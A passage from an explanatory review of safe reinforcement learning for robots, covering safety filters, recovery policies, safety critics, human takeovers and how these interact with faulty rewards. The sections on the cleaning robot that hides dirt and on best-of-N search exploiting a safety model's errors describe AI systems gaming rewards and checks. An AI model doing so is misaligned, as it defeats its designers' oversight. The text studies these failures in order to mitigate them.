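Wear is harder to measure, so Telrandhe and Sharma used joint movement as a rough substitute. They recorded about 7,700 degrees per successful attempt, summed over all the joints, which is more than 21 full turns. They had to re-seat the arm's wrist link after the first two ten-minute sessions. Simulated joints do not usually loosen, so a simulated robot's body is usually unchanged even after 2,900,000 steps.

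The simulated scenes also contain no people. If an arm swings past the edge of the table after a rolling peg, the simulator may record a lost peg and a reset, but it cannot record that someone was standing there.

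## Simulation experiments on safety filters combined with faulty rewards

A safety filter, also called a shield, is meant to prevent mistakes, whereas a reset repairs the scene after one. Unlike the Lagrangian method, a filter can work from the first step of training. It also changes what the robot experiences and therefore what it learns, and researchers disagree about whether this keeps the policy from learning about danger. A filter checks only for the hazards its designers listed, even if the reward encourages others.

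### Propose, check, replace, update

Suppose the arm carrying the glass may not move faster than 0.5 metres a second near a person. With a filter in the training loop, each control step runs as follows:

1. The policy proposes a command, such as 0.8 metres a second.
2. The filter predicts the effects of the command and compares them with the constraint.
3. The filter passes a safe command unchanged and replaces an unsafe one, here perhaps with 0.5.
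4. The robot carries out the command, and the software records the new state and the reward.
5. The learning algorithm updates the policy.

The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes three designs for safety filters. *Replacement* swaps an unsafe command for a random safe one or for a fixed fallback, such as braking. *Projection* picks the safe command closest to the one the policy proposed. *Masking* lets the policy choose only from safe commands.

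The way the filter replaces unsafe actions affects exploration. If the policy draws speeds from a normal distribution around 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 16% of its proposals exceed the limit of 0.5, and projection reduces them all to 0.5. The robot then practises at the limit far more often than at any other speed. Random replacement spreads those steps over all the safe speeds, but many of those speeds suit the task badly.

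A safety filter has to look more than one step ahead, because a fast arm can't stop instantly. The filter in *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) simulates a small drone's next 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds. It accepts a command only if the drone can still reach a set of states where a backup controller can keep it safe. This requires a model of the drone's physics and a limit on how wrong that model can be.

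### What the learner hears about a correction

After a correction there are two commands, the proposed 0.8 and the executed 0.5, and the engineers have to decide which one the learning algorithm receives. The survey lists four options.

| Record passed to the learner | What the policy learns in the example |
|---|---|
| Proposed command, with the reward that followed | Proposing 0.8 near a person turns out well |
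| Proposed command, with a penalty for the correction | Proposing 0.8 near a person is a bad idea |
| Executed command, with the reward that followed | Moving at 0.5 turns out well; nothing about 0.8 |
| Penalised proposal and executed command, as two records | 0.8 is bad and 0.5 is good |

The choice depends partly on the algorithm. *On-policy* algorithms learn only from actions that the current policy chose, so the executed command is unsuitable for them. *Off-policy* algorithms can learn from actions chosen by any source.

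The first option gives an accurate record as long as the filter is running, because proposing 0.8 does lead to a safe movement at 0.5. It becomes dangerous only if somebody switches the filter off.

### Snakes and spacecraft without their shields

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested a safety filter, called a shield, on agents playing a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A player wins by eating all its apples first or by making the rival crash. At each crossing, the shield calculated the risk of a collision in the near future for every corridor and closed those above a limit. Some agents also lost 100 points for each corridor the shield closed, the same penalty as for losing a game. After training, every agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one.

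| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield with a 1% risk limit, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with a 1% risk limit, penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with a 50% risk limit, penalty | 741 | 925 |

Without a shield, the agent that had trained unprotected clearly performed best. It had crashed often enough to learn how much reward a crash loses. The penalties closed less than half of the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that an agent learns less from a penalty several moves before a possible crash than from the crash itself, because it can't easily connect the penalty with the crash.

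Agents that control simulated machines can also come to depend on a safety filter, but they don't always. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) describes agents that steer one spacecraft to dock with another. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls from about 0.5 metres a second at 150 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres. In a two-dimensional version, agents trained with the filter and no penalty docked in 92% of tests with the filter on and 34% with it off. With a small penalty for each correction, the figures were 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, the penalised agents did about as well with the filter as without it (89% and 92%), and agents that balanced a pendulum never needed it. Even within one setting, some of the ten training runs produced a dependent agent and others did not, although the runs differed only in their random seed.

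### A theorem in favour of filters

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that training under a filter can lead to the best performance that any safe policy could achieve. The filter must stop every action from which a violation could become unavoidable and allow every other action.

A perfect filter changes only unsafe actions, so a policy that acts through it can carry out every safe action and no unsafe ones. The best policy available through the filter is therefore the best safe policy. The theorem also requires that training starts in safe states, that the physics does not change over time, that the learning algorithm would find the best policy in an ordinary task, and that the same filter stays on after training.

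Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks and five training runs each. One filter simulated the proposed command followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the command only if the car could still come to a stop. No violations occurred with this filter, and the final policies scored at least as well as policies trained without a filter. A second filter used a neural network to estimate the danger. It allowed some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered methods.

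The first filter works because a stopped car is safe, but a humanoid robot in mid-step has no such safe state to fall back on. Oh and colleagues also note that calculating a perfect filter exactly becomes impractical beyond about six continuous variables, and an arm with six joints has twelve, counting each joint's position and speed. Engineers will therefore usually have a filter that is too lax, too strict, or both in different situations.

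The theorem and the Snake results are compatible, because the theorem concerns robots whose filter stays on, and the shielded snakes did badly only after their shield was removed. With the shield on, each of the four agents won between 906 and 925 games. Whether a robot can rely on its filter is still disputed. A dirty camera or a missed deadline can disable the filter without warning.

### How large a penalty preserves the skill

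Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested safety filtering on a simulated drone that had to follow a figure of eight. They combined three changes to training: filtering the actions, penalising the filter's corrections in proportion to their squared size, and starting each episode in a state the filter could certify as safe. The highest possible return was 250.

| Training | Return with the filter | Return without it |
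|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a small penalty, the policy could not fly the course without its filter. With a penalty of 10, it still could, and its return was only about 3 points lower. However, every policy in the table broke the constraints without the filter, so the penalty did not make it safe to remove the filter. The filter made the greatest difference during training, where it cut violations from 83% of steps to 0.2%.

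Policies trained without a filter also performed poorly when one was added later. They kept issuing forbidden commands, and the filter's repeated corrections made the drone jerk back and forth (*chattering*). On a real drone, policies trained in simulation with the filter scored up to 316 out of 375, against 264 for those trained with neither a filter nor a penalty. But penalising violations in unfiltered training reached 312, so on this easier task the filter improved final performance little more than a penalty did.

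The practical conclusion is to train with the filter the robot will use later, and still penalise corrections in case the filter fails. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) likewise pairs each policy with the same filter in training and in use, so that the policy learns to avoid needless corrections. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains a simulated four-legged robot with an added term that reduces the mismatch between policy and filter.

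### Credit for somebody else's movements

A filter that changes one command distorts the training data slightly, but a recovery policy can distort them much more because it may control the robot for many time steps in a row. Suppose a walking robot leans too far and a recovery policy takes 20 time steps to right it. An ordinary on-policy update treats those 20 actions as the learning policy's own choices and adjusts that policy incorrectly.

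Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, derive a correction. The update depends on how the probability of a whole episode changes with the policy's parameters θ. The logarithm of that probability is

log P(episode) = Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ) + terms that do not contain θ,

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy chooses action aₜ in state sₜ, and the sum covers only the steps at which the policy was in control. The recovery policy's movements belong to the other terms, which disappear in the derivative. The correct update therefore skips the recovery steps but still counts any reward they earned. Daneshmand and colleagues call this masking, and it works even if the recovery policy always responds to a given state in the same way, where the standard statistical correction is undefined.

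Masking alone was not enough because it removes the steps closest to danger from the update. In one comparison on a simulated cheetah, it earned the lowest reward of all the variants. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore also calculate the value of a recovery directly from its outcome and train the policy to imitate the recovery policy's successful movements. They compared the full method with ordinary training on three simulated robots.

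| Robot | Falls in ordinary training | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction, counting falls while training the recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 21-fold |
| Four-legged "ant" | 37,600 | 866 | 2-fold |
| Unitree Go1 quadruped | 17,458 | 830 | 2.8-fold |

The last column gives the fair comparison for an engineer who starts from scratch and trains only once, because training the recovery policy also involves falls. The advantage grows if several later training runs reuse the same recovery policy.

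The ant results also provide evidence on whether a trained policy still depends on its recovery policy. The ant's recovery policy was poor, and nearly 9% of interventions ended in a fall. Yet when Daneshmand and colleagues switched recovery off after training, the ant still earned a reward of 3,124 and fell 90 times, while an ant from ordinary training earned 299 and fell 939 times. A policy can therefore learn to avoid falls without the recovery policy if it learns from that policy during training. The Go1 still relied on its recovery policy for about 5% of steps at the end of training, and Daneshmand and colleagues recommend keeping it permanently. They also found that a bad enough recovery policy is worse than none, since one caused about three times as many falls as ordinary training on a two-legged walker.

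### Four combinations of reward and constraint

These experiments mostly assume that the reward specifies the right behavior. If it doesn't, the result depends on whether the constraint covers every harm that matters. The example of the arm with the glass can illustrate all four combinations of a correct or faulty reward with a complete or incomplete constraint.

| | Constraint covers every harm | Constraint leaves some harms out |
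|---|---|---|
| **Right reward** | The arm learns the task without damage | Unlisted damage during training, less afterwards |
| **Wrong reward** | No damage, but the task may never get done | The reward can drive the arm into unlisted harm |

If the reward is correct and the constraint is complete, the theorem of Oh and colleagues applies, at least when the filter is perfect. The arm may learn slowly, but it breaks nothing while learning.

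Suppose the reward is still correct but the filter checks only for collisions, not drops. Exploration noise then opens the gripper as often as before, and 500 training episodes still break about 130 glasses. The policy gradually learns to keep the gripper closed because the reward counts a broken glass as a failure. The breakage during training is tolerable if the robot is handling tumblers, but not if it is handling anything irreplaceable.

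A safety filter that blocks every unsafe action can sometimes compensate for a faulty reward. In the earlier example, the arm lost 1 point per step and gained 100 for reaching the shelf, so dropping the glass immediately (−1) scored higher than carrying it carefully (−200). If a filter blocks every drop and episodes are limited to 400 steps, standing still scores −400, so carrying the glass carefully becomes the better choice.

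The filter compensates for the faulty reward only because this loophole happened to involve a listed harm. It would not stop the arm that earned points for every step of holding the glass and so put off placing it on the shelf, because holding a glass harms nobody. Singha therefore suggests combining constraints with a method that discounts doubtful rewards, but assumes that the constraints are correct.

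The fourth combination is the dangerous one. Suppose the filter blocks drops and collisions but its designers did not think to list spills, and the reward again subtracts 1 point per step. The arm can reach the shelf, one metre away, in 50 steps (one second) if it accelerates at 4 metres per second squared for the first half of the trip and brakes equally hard for the second. In a glass 7 centimetres wide, filled to 1 centimetre below the rim, the tilted surface reaches the rim at about 2.8 metres per second squared, even without sloshing. The fast trip scores +50, compared with −200 for the careful one. The arm therefore takes the fast trip and spills onto the table every time, and the filter does not intervene because spills are not on its list.

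### Life at the edge of the permitted region

A faulty reward can also make a policy exceed a limit that the filter checks. If the reward favours speed and the filter allows up to 0.5 metres a second, the policy that earns the most reward moves at exactly 0.5 whenever it can. Suppose the speed sensor has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. A policy that holds its measured speed at 0.5 then actually exceeds the limit about half the time, whereas one that moves at 0.4 is five standard deviations below the limit and almost never exceeds it by accident.

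In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a simple task in which reward and constraint conflict. An object on a line must stay between −1 and 1, but the reward is highest at −2 and 2. FAITH trains a neural network as the safety filter and trains the task policy with that filter in place, using the task reward alone. The resulting policy moved the object to the edge of the permitted region, braking just in time, and kept it inside in every test that started from a state where this was possible.

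That success depended on giving enough weight to avoiding danger when training the filter, which balances this against changing the command as little as possible. Halving the maximum weight on danger did almost no harm, but when Zhang and colleagues cut it to a quarter of its original value, the object left the permitted region in practically every run. An engineer who tested only the higher weights would not have seen how close the filter was to failing.

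FAITH also shows that a filter can cause an event it was not designed to prevent. Zhang and colleagues simulated pushing a humanoid robot next to a region that represented a person. The constraint forbade any part of the robot from entering the region but did not count falling as unsafe. The robot stayed out of the region in 22% of trials without a filter and 85% with FAITH, partly because it learned to let itself fall away from the person. A real humanoid did the same when pushed hard, with boxes in place of the person.

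Toppling away is sensible if the robot would otherwise land on somebody. The reward also included penalties for hitting the robot's head and hands. But the filter accounts only for the region that somebody marked, so a second person on the far side, outside any marked region, would not affect its output. Zhang and colleagues did not measure impact forces or injuries.

### Searching for the filter's mistakes

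A further problem is that learned filters sometimes accept actions they should reject. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses what happens when a program then searches for high reward among the accepted options. The paper mainly concerns language models that write N answers, discard those a safety model rejects and return the one with the highest score. The mathematics also applies to a robot that generates N independent movement plans and carries out the best.

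Suppose the filter wrongly accepts a few plans that would break the glass, and these plans also score highest because they are fast. If they make up a fraction ε of all the plans, the program picks one of them with probability

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

With ε = 0.001, choosing among ten plans breaks the glass about 1% of the time. With 1,000 plans this rises to 63%, and with 5,000 to more than 99%. The filter is equally accurate in all three cases, and the risk rises only because the search is more thorough. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability can approach 1 even if the average errors of both the filter and the reward are arbitrarily small, so high average accuracy doesn't establish that a filter is safe to optimise against.

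They also prove that the search can amplify the filter's mistakes only to a limited extent if the final choices remain close to the ordinary mix of accepted plans, measured by the same χ² that Laidlaw and colleagues use. If 0.1% of accepted plans are unsafe and χ² is 2, the chance of choosing an unsafe one is at most about 4.6%.

### Filters that forbid the task

Designers who worry about gaps in the filter may make it stricter, but a strict filter can make the task impossible. If the filter keeps the glass at least 20 centimetres from every solid object, the arm can never set it on the shelf, and the best remaining policy is to wait, whatever the reward.

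Könighofer and colleagues observed a milder version. The shield with the 1% limit closed any corridor with a slight risk of collision, including some that contained apples, which gave the rival snake time to finish its own apples and win. The survey of filters describes an extreme case, in which the software can verify only one or a few actions as safe in each state, so the robot can't try enough alternatives to learn anything.

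A stricter filter is not always safer. Zhang and colleagues compared FAITH with a simpler filter on a humanoid walking task. Both kept the robot out of the protected region in 99.95% of trials, but FAITH scored 2,365 points, while the simpler filter, at its strictest setting, scored 2,094. Without a filter, the robot scored 2,428 but stayed out of the region in only 80% of trials.

### The cleaning robot that hid the dirt

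Constraints can also target reward hacking directly if the designers list the ways to cheat. In the classic example, which Liu and colleagues trace to a 2016 paper by Amodei and others, a cleaning robot earns reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its cameras. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a small simulation of a similar robot.

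The robot moves on a grid of 25 squares with four pieces of dirt and a bin, and has 40 steps per episode. It can pick up one piece at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover a piece with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, and the proxy reward is the increase in that count. The true objective is the number of pieces delivered to the bin. The robot can therefore earn proxy reward without advancing the true objective, either by covering dirt or by picking it up and never delivering it.

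A robot trained on the sensor alone covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none. Osei then subtracted 2 points each time the robot covered dirt or ended an episode still holding dirt. The robot trained with this penalty covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces. Both robots had the same final sensor score, 23 out of 24, so nobody could have distinguished them by the proxy reward.

Osei also proves an identity for this grid. In every episode,

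proxy total = true total + cost total,

where the cost is 1 for each use of either trick. A delivered piece adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to the true total. A covered or undelivered piece adds 1 to the proxy and 1 to the cost. If a hard limit kept the cost at or below K, the number of deliveries would therefore be at least the proxy total minus K. The experiment used a penalty instead of a hard limit, so this guarantee did not apply to the trained robot.

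The second robot's totals were 3 = 2 + 1. The 1 means that it still held an undelivered piece at the end, although Osei describes the final policy as free of both tricks. The first robot's figures are slightly inconsistent, because Osei gives its proxy total as 2, but its final score of 23 is 3 more than the 20 clean squares at the start.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the cost, because the second robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each batch of its training data came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which weren't used to train the first robot. Both robots trained and were tested on a single layout, so the second may have learned one route to the bin rather than a general habit of using it.

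The identity holds because Osei designed the grid and knew every way to fool the sensor. If the robot could also cover its camera, as in the 2016 example, and all the squares then looked clean, the proxy total would be 4 and the cost 0. The formula would predict four deliveries even though all the dirt was still on the floor.

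## Experiments in which robots learn on real hardware

Nearly all the falls and collisions in the last two sections happened in simulators. On real hardware, engineers try to keep them rare from the first attempt. They usually let one policy learn the task and have a second policy, or a person, take over when the robot is close to danger. The experiments differ mainly in how the robot detects danger and how much its engineers have to know beforehand.

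### A recovery policy for a walking robot

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early demonstration from Google on the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that weighs 12.7 kilograms. A learner policy chose settings such as the rhythm of the steps, and a conventional controller turned these into motor torques. A separate recovery policy served only to bring the robot back to a balanced stance. It took over whenever the robot entered the *safety trigger set*, a list of warning signs such as a body tilt of more than about 15 degrees or a sideways speed above half a metre a second. The learner lost 1 point of reward for every step it spent under the recovery policy.

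| Task | Training time | Falls | Steps under the recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking with less energy | 45 minutes | 0 | 20% at first, almost none at the end |
| Walking with the feet close together | 29 minutes | 0 | 6.8% at first |
| Balancing on two legs | 28 minutes | 4 | 82.5% at first, 67.5% at the end |

The paper gives the number of falls in the last task as "less than 5"; the exact number comes from Yang's article *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (2022). The training times add up to 102 minutes, although the paper's abstract gives 115. If the risk of a fall were constant, 74 minutes without one would be compatible with an average of one fall every 25 minutes. On two legs, the recovery policy controlled the robot most of the time even at the end, so the low number of falls there reflects the recovery policy more than the learner.

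The paper's main new idea was a rule for when the recovery policy should return control to the learner. It would do so only if an approximate physics model predicted that the learner would stay out of the trigger set for the next few steps. In a simulated version of the narrow walk, extending this prediction from zero to about a third of a second cut falls from 551 to 204, though the recovery policy also took over nearly twice as often. On the real robot, the prediction took too long to compute, so the recovery policy kept control for a fixed one second instead. The hardware results therefore support using two policies but don't test the prediction.

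These results also depend on careful preparation. Yang and colleagues adjusted the trigger set on the real robot while it followed a random policy, and the table would not include any falls during that stage. On hardware, they replaced their learned recovery policy with a conventional controller tuned in simulation because the controller worked better.

### Estimating danger several steps ahead

Tilt and speed are good warning signs for a robot whose main hazard is falling over. An arm that pushes a plug into a circuit board has no equally simple sign of trouble, so engineers train a safety critic to estimate the danger of each action. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, trained one with the standard equation

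Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × average of Q(s′, a′).

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated risk of taking action a in state s. The label c is 1 if a violation happens at this step and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a discount factor, set to 0.99. This is a *Bellman equation*, which defines the current value in terms of the value one step later. The factor (1 − c) stops the calculation at the first violation, which keeps Q between 0 and 1.

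Q is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, if the arm is certain to hit the board ten steps from now, and about 0.45 if the chance is 50%. During training, the software repeatedly adjusts the critic's output for each recorded step towards the right-hand side of the equation. A recorded accident therefore raises the estimated risk of the movement just before it, and then of each earlier movement in turn.

The recovery policy takes over when Q reaches a threshold, which was 0.65 for the plug. Shithil and Liu chose the thresholds that best separated safe actions from unsafe ones in 50 successful and 50 failed attempts, so 0.65 is a setting for an imperfect detector, not a tolerable level of risk or the robot's risk of an accident. If Q were an exact measure of risk, this threshold would be lenient. It would allow an action with a 60% chance of an immediate violation and no later danger, or one that makes a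 violation certain more than 42 steps ahead.

A critic can also give a low estimate simply because it has never seen anything like the present situation. SEVI's critic therefore also calculates how much evidence supports each estimate:

uncertainty = β / (ν × (α − 1)).

The network outputs α, β and ν along with its risk estimate. Roughly, ν acts as the number of examples behind the estimate, while α and β describe how widely those examples vary. If β/(α − 1) is 1, ten examples give an uncertainty of 0.1 and two examples give 0.5. The recovery policy takes over when the uncertainty is 0.45 or above, even if the estimated risk is low. The whole check took 2.6 milliseconds on the real robot, versus 8.2 milliseconds for the usual method of comparing several critics.

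To test whether this measure of uncertainty reflects a lack of data, Shithil and Liu trained critics on 20, 100 or 200 recordings of the arm getting stuck between two ports. The uncertainty on 50 new recordings of the same failure fell as the number of training recordings rose.

The recovery policy learned from 200 demonstrations in which a person steered the arm away from a near-failure. Its reward was the negative of the critic's risk estimate, which is only a proxy for the actual risk. If the critic rates a dangerous position as safe, this reward encourages the policy to move the arm there. A second training term limits this problem by keeping the policy close to the demonstrations.

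### Three hours with a USB plug

Shithil and Liu tested SEVI on a Franka arm that had to pick up a USB plug and insert it into a slot on a motherboard. The arm's behaviour was unsafe if it pressed too hard or entered a forbidden region of the board. People marked the start of each failure by hand and counted an unbroken stretch of unsafe behaviour as one failure. The researchers trained each method in three separate three-hour sessions, then tested the final policy from each session on 50 attempts.

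| Training method | Unsafe events per session | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain learning from demonstrations and practice | 56 | 71% |
| Penalty for violations | 37 | 70% |
| Standard safety critic with a recovery policy | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI without the uncertainty rule | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI | 15 | 83% |

The standard critic did little better than a penalty, even though it could use the same recovery policy as SEVI. Most of the improvement came from the uncertainty rule, which cut the events from 32 to 15. The rule also raised the success rate, so the added caution did not hinder learning in this task.

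Even with SEVI, an unsafe event happened about once every 12 minutes. A light touch in a forbidden region counts the same as a blow that cracks the board. When Shithil and Liu added unfamiliar objects and rearranged the cables, the critic detected only 57% of unsafe attempts, compared with 82% in the familiar scene. They state that SEVI cannot guarantee zero violations.

Training the critic also required failures. The set used to choose the thresholds contained 50 failed attempts, nearly as many as plain learning caused in a whole session, and the experiment on uncertainty used another 250. An operator can stage such failures gently and reuse the recordings, so they may do less harm than accidents during exploration, but they are not counted among the 15 events in the table.

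### Failure-Aware RL

SEVI's critic produces a single estimate of all future danger. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a *world model*, a network trained to predict how the scene will change after each action and whether a failure will occur. Before the robot moves, the software simulates a few steps of the task policy in this model and adds up the predicted failures, giving later ones less weight. If the total is too high, a recovery policy chooses the action. The method is meant to prevent failures that require intervention while a robot that has already learned from demonstrations improves through practice.

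Li and colleagues built FailureBench, a set of four simulated tasks. The table shows how many episodes failed during a million steps of practice, with their world model and with a standard safety critic in its place.

| Task | What counts as a failure | World model | Standard critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a puck | The puck leaves the workspace | 951 | 1,251 |
| Kick a ball | The ball leaves the field | 879 | 1,687 |
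| Push a fragile object past a wall | The object hits the wall | 3,393 | 4,234 |
| Push an object past a vase | Anything hits the vase | 1,915 | 2,175 |

Failure-Aware RL had 43.6% fewer failed episodes on average than the same learning algorithm without protection, but failures were still frequent. In the task with the wall, the robot failed about once every 295 steps. The real arm in the same study ran at five commands a second. At that speed, a million steps would take about 56 hours, and the robot would break an object roughly every minute.

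Li and colleagues also tried three standard algorithms for training under a constraint, including the Lagrangian method. All started from the same pretrained policy but ended with far lower returns than Failure-Aware RL. In the puck task, Failure-Aware RL reached 4,594, while the Lagrangian method reached 421 and the other two 95 and 156. They suspect that these algorithms pull the policy away from what it learned from the demonstrations. The comparison covers only returns, so it doesn't show whether the constrained policies were safer. A policy with a low return could still be safer, because a robot that hardly touches the puck seldom pushes it off the table.

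Failure-Aware RL trained a real Franka arm to push an object past a wall, push another while a person moved a decorative flower into its way, and kick a ball across uneven turf. With 50 episodes of practice per task, it reduced failures by 73.1%. Failures were counted in time steps, so one long failure could count several times. A person spent 30 to 60 minutes preparing each task, partly by steering the robot into failures on purpose so that the world model would learn to recognise them.

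Li and colleagues also report that performance rose by 11.3% on average, which matches their policies' improvement over their own starting level. By the same calculation, the unprotected policies improved by 15.0%, although they started lower in all three tasks and finished lower in two. The hardware results provide good evidence of fewer failures but, because returns varied so much from episode to episode, little evidence of faster learning.

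### When the risky action earns more

Li and colleagues offer a proof that replacing risky actions helps the robot learn. The extra improvement is at least

p × δ × (1 − ε) − a term that shrinks with ε,

where p is the average chance that the task policy proposes a risky action and ε is the chance that the recovery policy's action is unsafe too. The remaining quantity, δ, is the amount by which safe actions are expected to earn more reward than risky ones. The proof assumes that δ is positive.

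This is reasonable if the reward is right. In the ball experiment, for instance, a ball that has left the field can't reach the goal. But the algorithm calculates δ from the proxy reward. For the arm that scores −1 for dropping the glass and −200 for carrying it to the shelf, δ is −199. If the policy proposes a drop 5% of the time and the recovery policy never fails, the formula gives about −10 instead of a gain.

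The recovery policy still saves the glass in this case, but the learning algorithm records each rescue as a poor result and makes the rescuing movement less likely in future. The policy being trained therefore keeps proposing the drop, and the glass breaks whenever the safety critic misses an attempt. If the critic misses one in a hundred, 500 attempts break about five glasses. A faulty reward can thus keep encouraging actions that the safety critic has to block throughout training, and the number of accidents then depends on how often the critic misses one.

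### Guarantees for a remote-controlled car

Some methods provide a mathematical guarantee by starting from a policy that the engineers already know to be safe. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the software draws many versions of the robot's physics, all compatible with what the engineers know. A new policy may run on the robot only if its expected cost stays within the budget in every version, with a margin for error. Suppose the budget is 1 and five versions predict costs of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.3. The software rejects the policy because 1.3 exceeds the budget, even though the average is only 0.56. As the robot collects data, the versions become more alike, and the software can accept bolder policies.

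The guarantee is that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of training. This works only if at least one sampled version is close to the truth. The proof therefore requires the number of samples M to satisfy

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − e^(−d(B²/2 + φ))).

In this formula, δ is half the permitted chance that the guarantee fails, d is the number of variables that describe the robot's state, B limits how far the real physics can differ from the engineers' first model, and φ grows as the required match becomes closer. With invented values of B = 2 and φ = 1 and a 95% guarantee, a robot with four state variables needs about 600,000 samples, and one with 45 needs more than 10⁵⁹. Vignola and colleagues call the bound conservative and find that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

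The paper's hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind some tyres. The car takes 60 commands a second, and each observation consists of 45 numbers. An ensemble of neural networks replaced the statistical model in the proof, so the theorem does not cover this experiment. In three training runs, the car kept the energy lost in collisions within the set limit and improved on its starting policy, which came from recordings of real drives. A version that checked only the average prediction lost more energy in collisions.

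Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, keep the safe starting policy available as a fallback. The learner may act as long as

cost so far + worst-case estimate of the cost still to come < budget.

The estimate assumes that the car takes the proposed action and then follows the fallback. If the budget is 1, the cost so far is 0.4 and the estimate is 0.5, the learner may proceed because the total is only 0.9. If the next action raises the estimate to 0.65, the total exceeds the budget and the fallback takes over. The learner also practises in a learned simulator, where each drive ends when the fallback would step in. The learner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback would have earned, which encourages it to look for better routes that don't need the fallback.

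On a similar race car, training started with a policy from a physics simulator. Over five training runs, the final policies earned about twice the reward of the starting policy, and the measured cost stayed within the budget throughout.

Both guarantees require strong assumptions, namely that random disturbances follow a normal distribution and that the physics is smooth within known limits. Wendl and colleagues also assume that, from every state, the fallback's expected cost is no higher than the best permitted policy's. A slow car may nearly meet this condition, but a walking robot may fall if its fallback takes over mid-stride.

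The guarantees also cover only average cost, so they permit rare disasters. Wendl and colleagues write that separating the reward from the constraint prevents reward hacking, but it only stops the policy from gaining reward through harms that the cost function measures. The policy can still exploit harmless loopholes, such as holding the glass forever.

### A person with a foot pedal

Many robots learn under the supervision of a person who can take control. Unlike the mentor in the theorems about asking for help, a real operator can't respond within a single step and has to act before a failure happens. The operator's decisions therefore contain information about situations that only look dangerous.

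*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses records of when a human operator takes over to train a 16-joint robot hand mounted on a Franka arm. The operator presses a foot pedal to take over, then steers the arm with a hand-held controller and the fingers with a glove. The software labels every time step by whether the pedal was on. A world model learns from these labels to predict the chance that the operator will take over at the next step, and training discourages actions that make a takeover likely.

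The system, called WHIRL, also limits exploration from the start. The robot keeps a fixed policy copied from 15 to 30 demonstrations and learns only small corrections to it. Random, independent changes to the 16 finger joints would usually ruin a grasp, so the corrections move the fingers in a few coordinated patterns.

| Task | Demonstrations alone | Practice with takeovers | Practice with predicted takeovers |
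|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 20 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Pick up a LEGO piece | 19 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Pick up and place an object | 13 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Pull open a drawer | 11 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Open a drawer, fill it and close it | 7 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The predictions also reduced the operator's work. At the end of training on the drawer task, the operator controlled 1.8% of the robot's steps with the predictions and 11.3% without them. This 84% reduction was the largest of the five tasks. Each result comes from a single training run with the same operator, who knew to take over only when the robot was about to drop the object or leave the workspace.

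A prediction of takeovers is a proxy for danger, and it reflects the operator's habits. The robot learns to avoid the edge of the table if the operator is nervous about it, but if the operator never notices that a cable is wearing through, neither the labels nor the policy will account for it. Yin and colleagues recognise part of this problem and keep the prediction out of the robot's long-term estimate of reward. They measure success and the operator's share of control, but not how many objects the hand dropped before the operator could react.

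SEVI and Failure-Aware RL automate more of the person's role, since their recovery policies take over without anyone pressing a pedal. But much of the human work has moved from the training session to the preparation, when people demonstrated recoveries for the policies to learn from and supplied or labelled the failures.

### Rules written after a collision

A safety critic needs many examples before it recognises a hazard, whereas a person who backs a trolley into a cupboard usually needs only one. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can also learn from a single accident. A language model writes programs to control the robot, then revises the programs and its own notes based on the results. The model itself doesn't change, and no policy trains on a reward, so this is learning by trial and error but not reinforcement learning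 in the usual sense.

The robots had several accidents during the experiments. A mobile robot turned on the spot and swung the back of its base into a cabinet. From then on, the agent checked the area that the base would sweep in each movement. A Franka arm moved into an unusual posture and hit a camera with its elbow. The agent then restricted the arm to ordinary postures, kept it away from the cameras, and recalibrated the camera it had hit. Later, a banana lay so close to that camera that the forearm would have passed within about a centimetre of the camera, so the agent asked the operator to move the banana.

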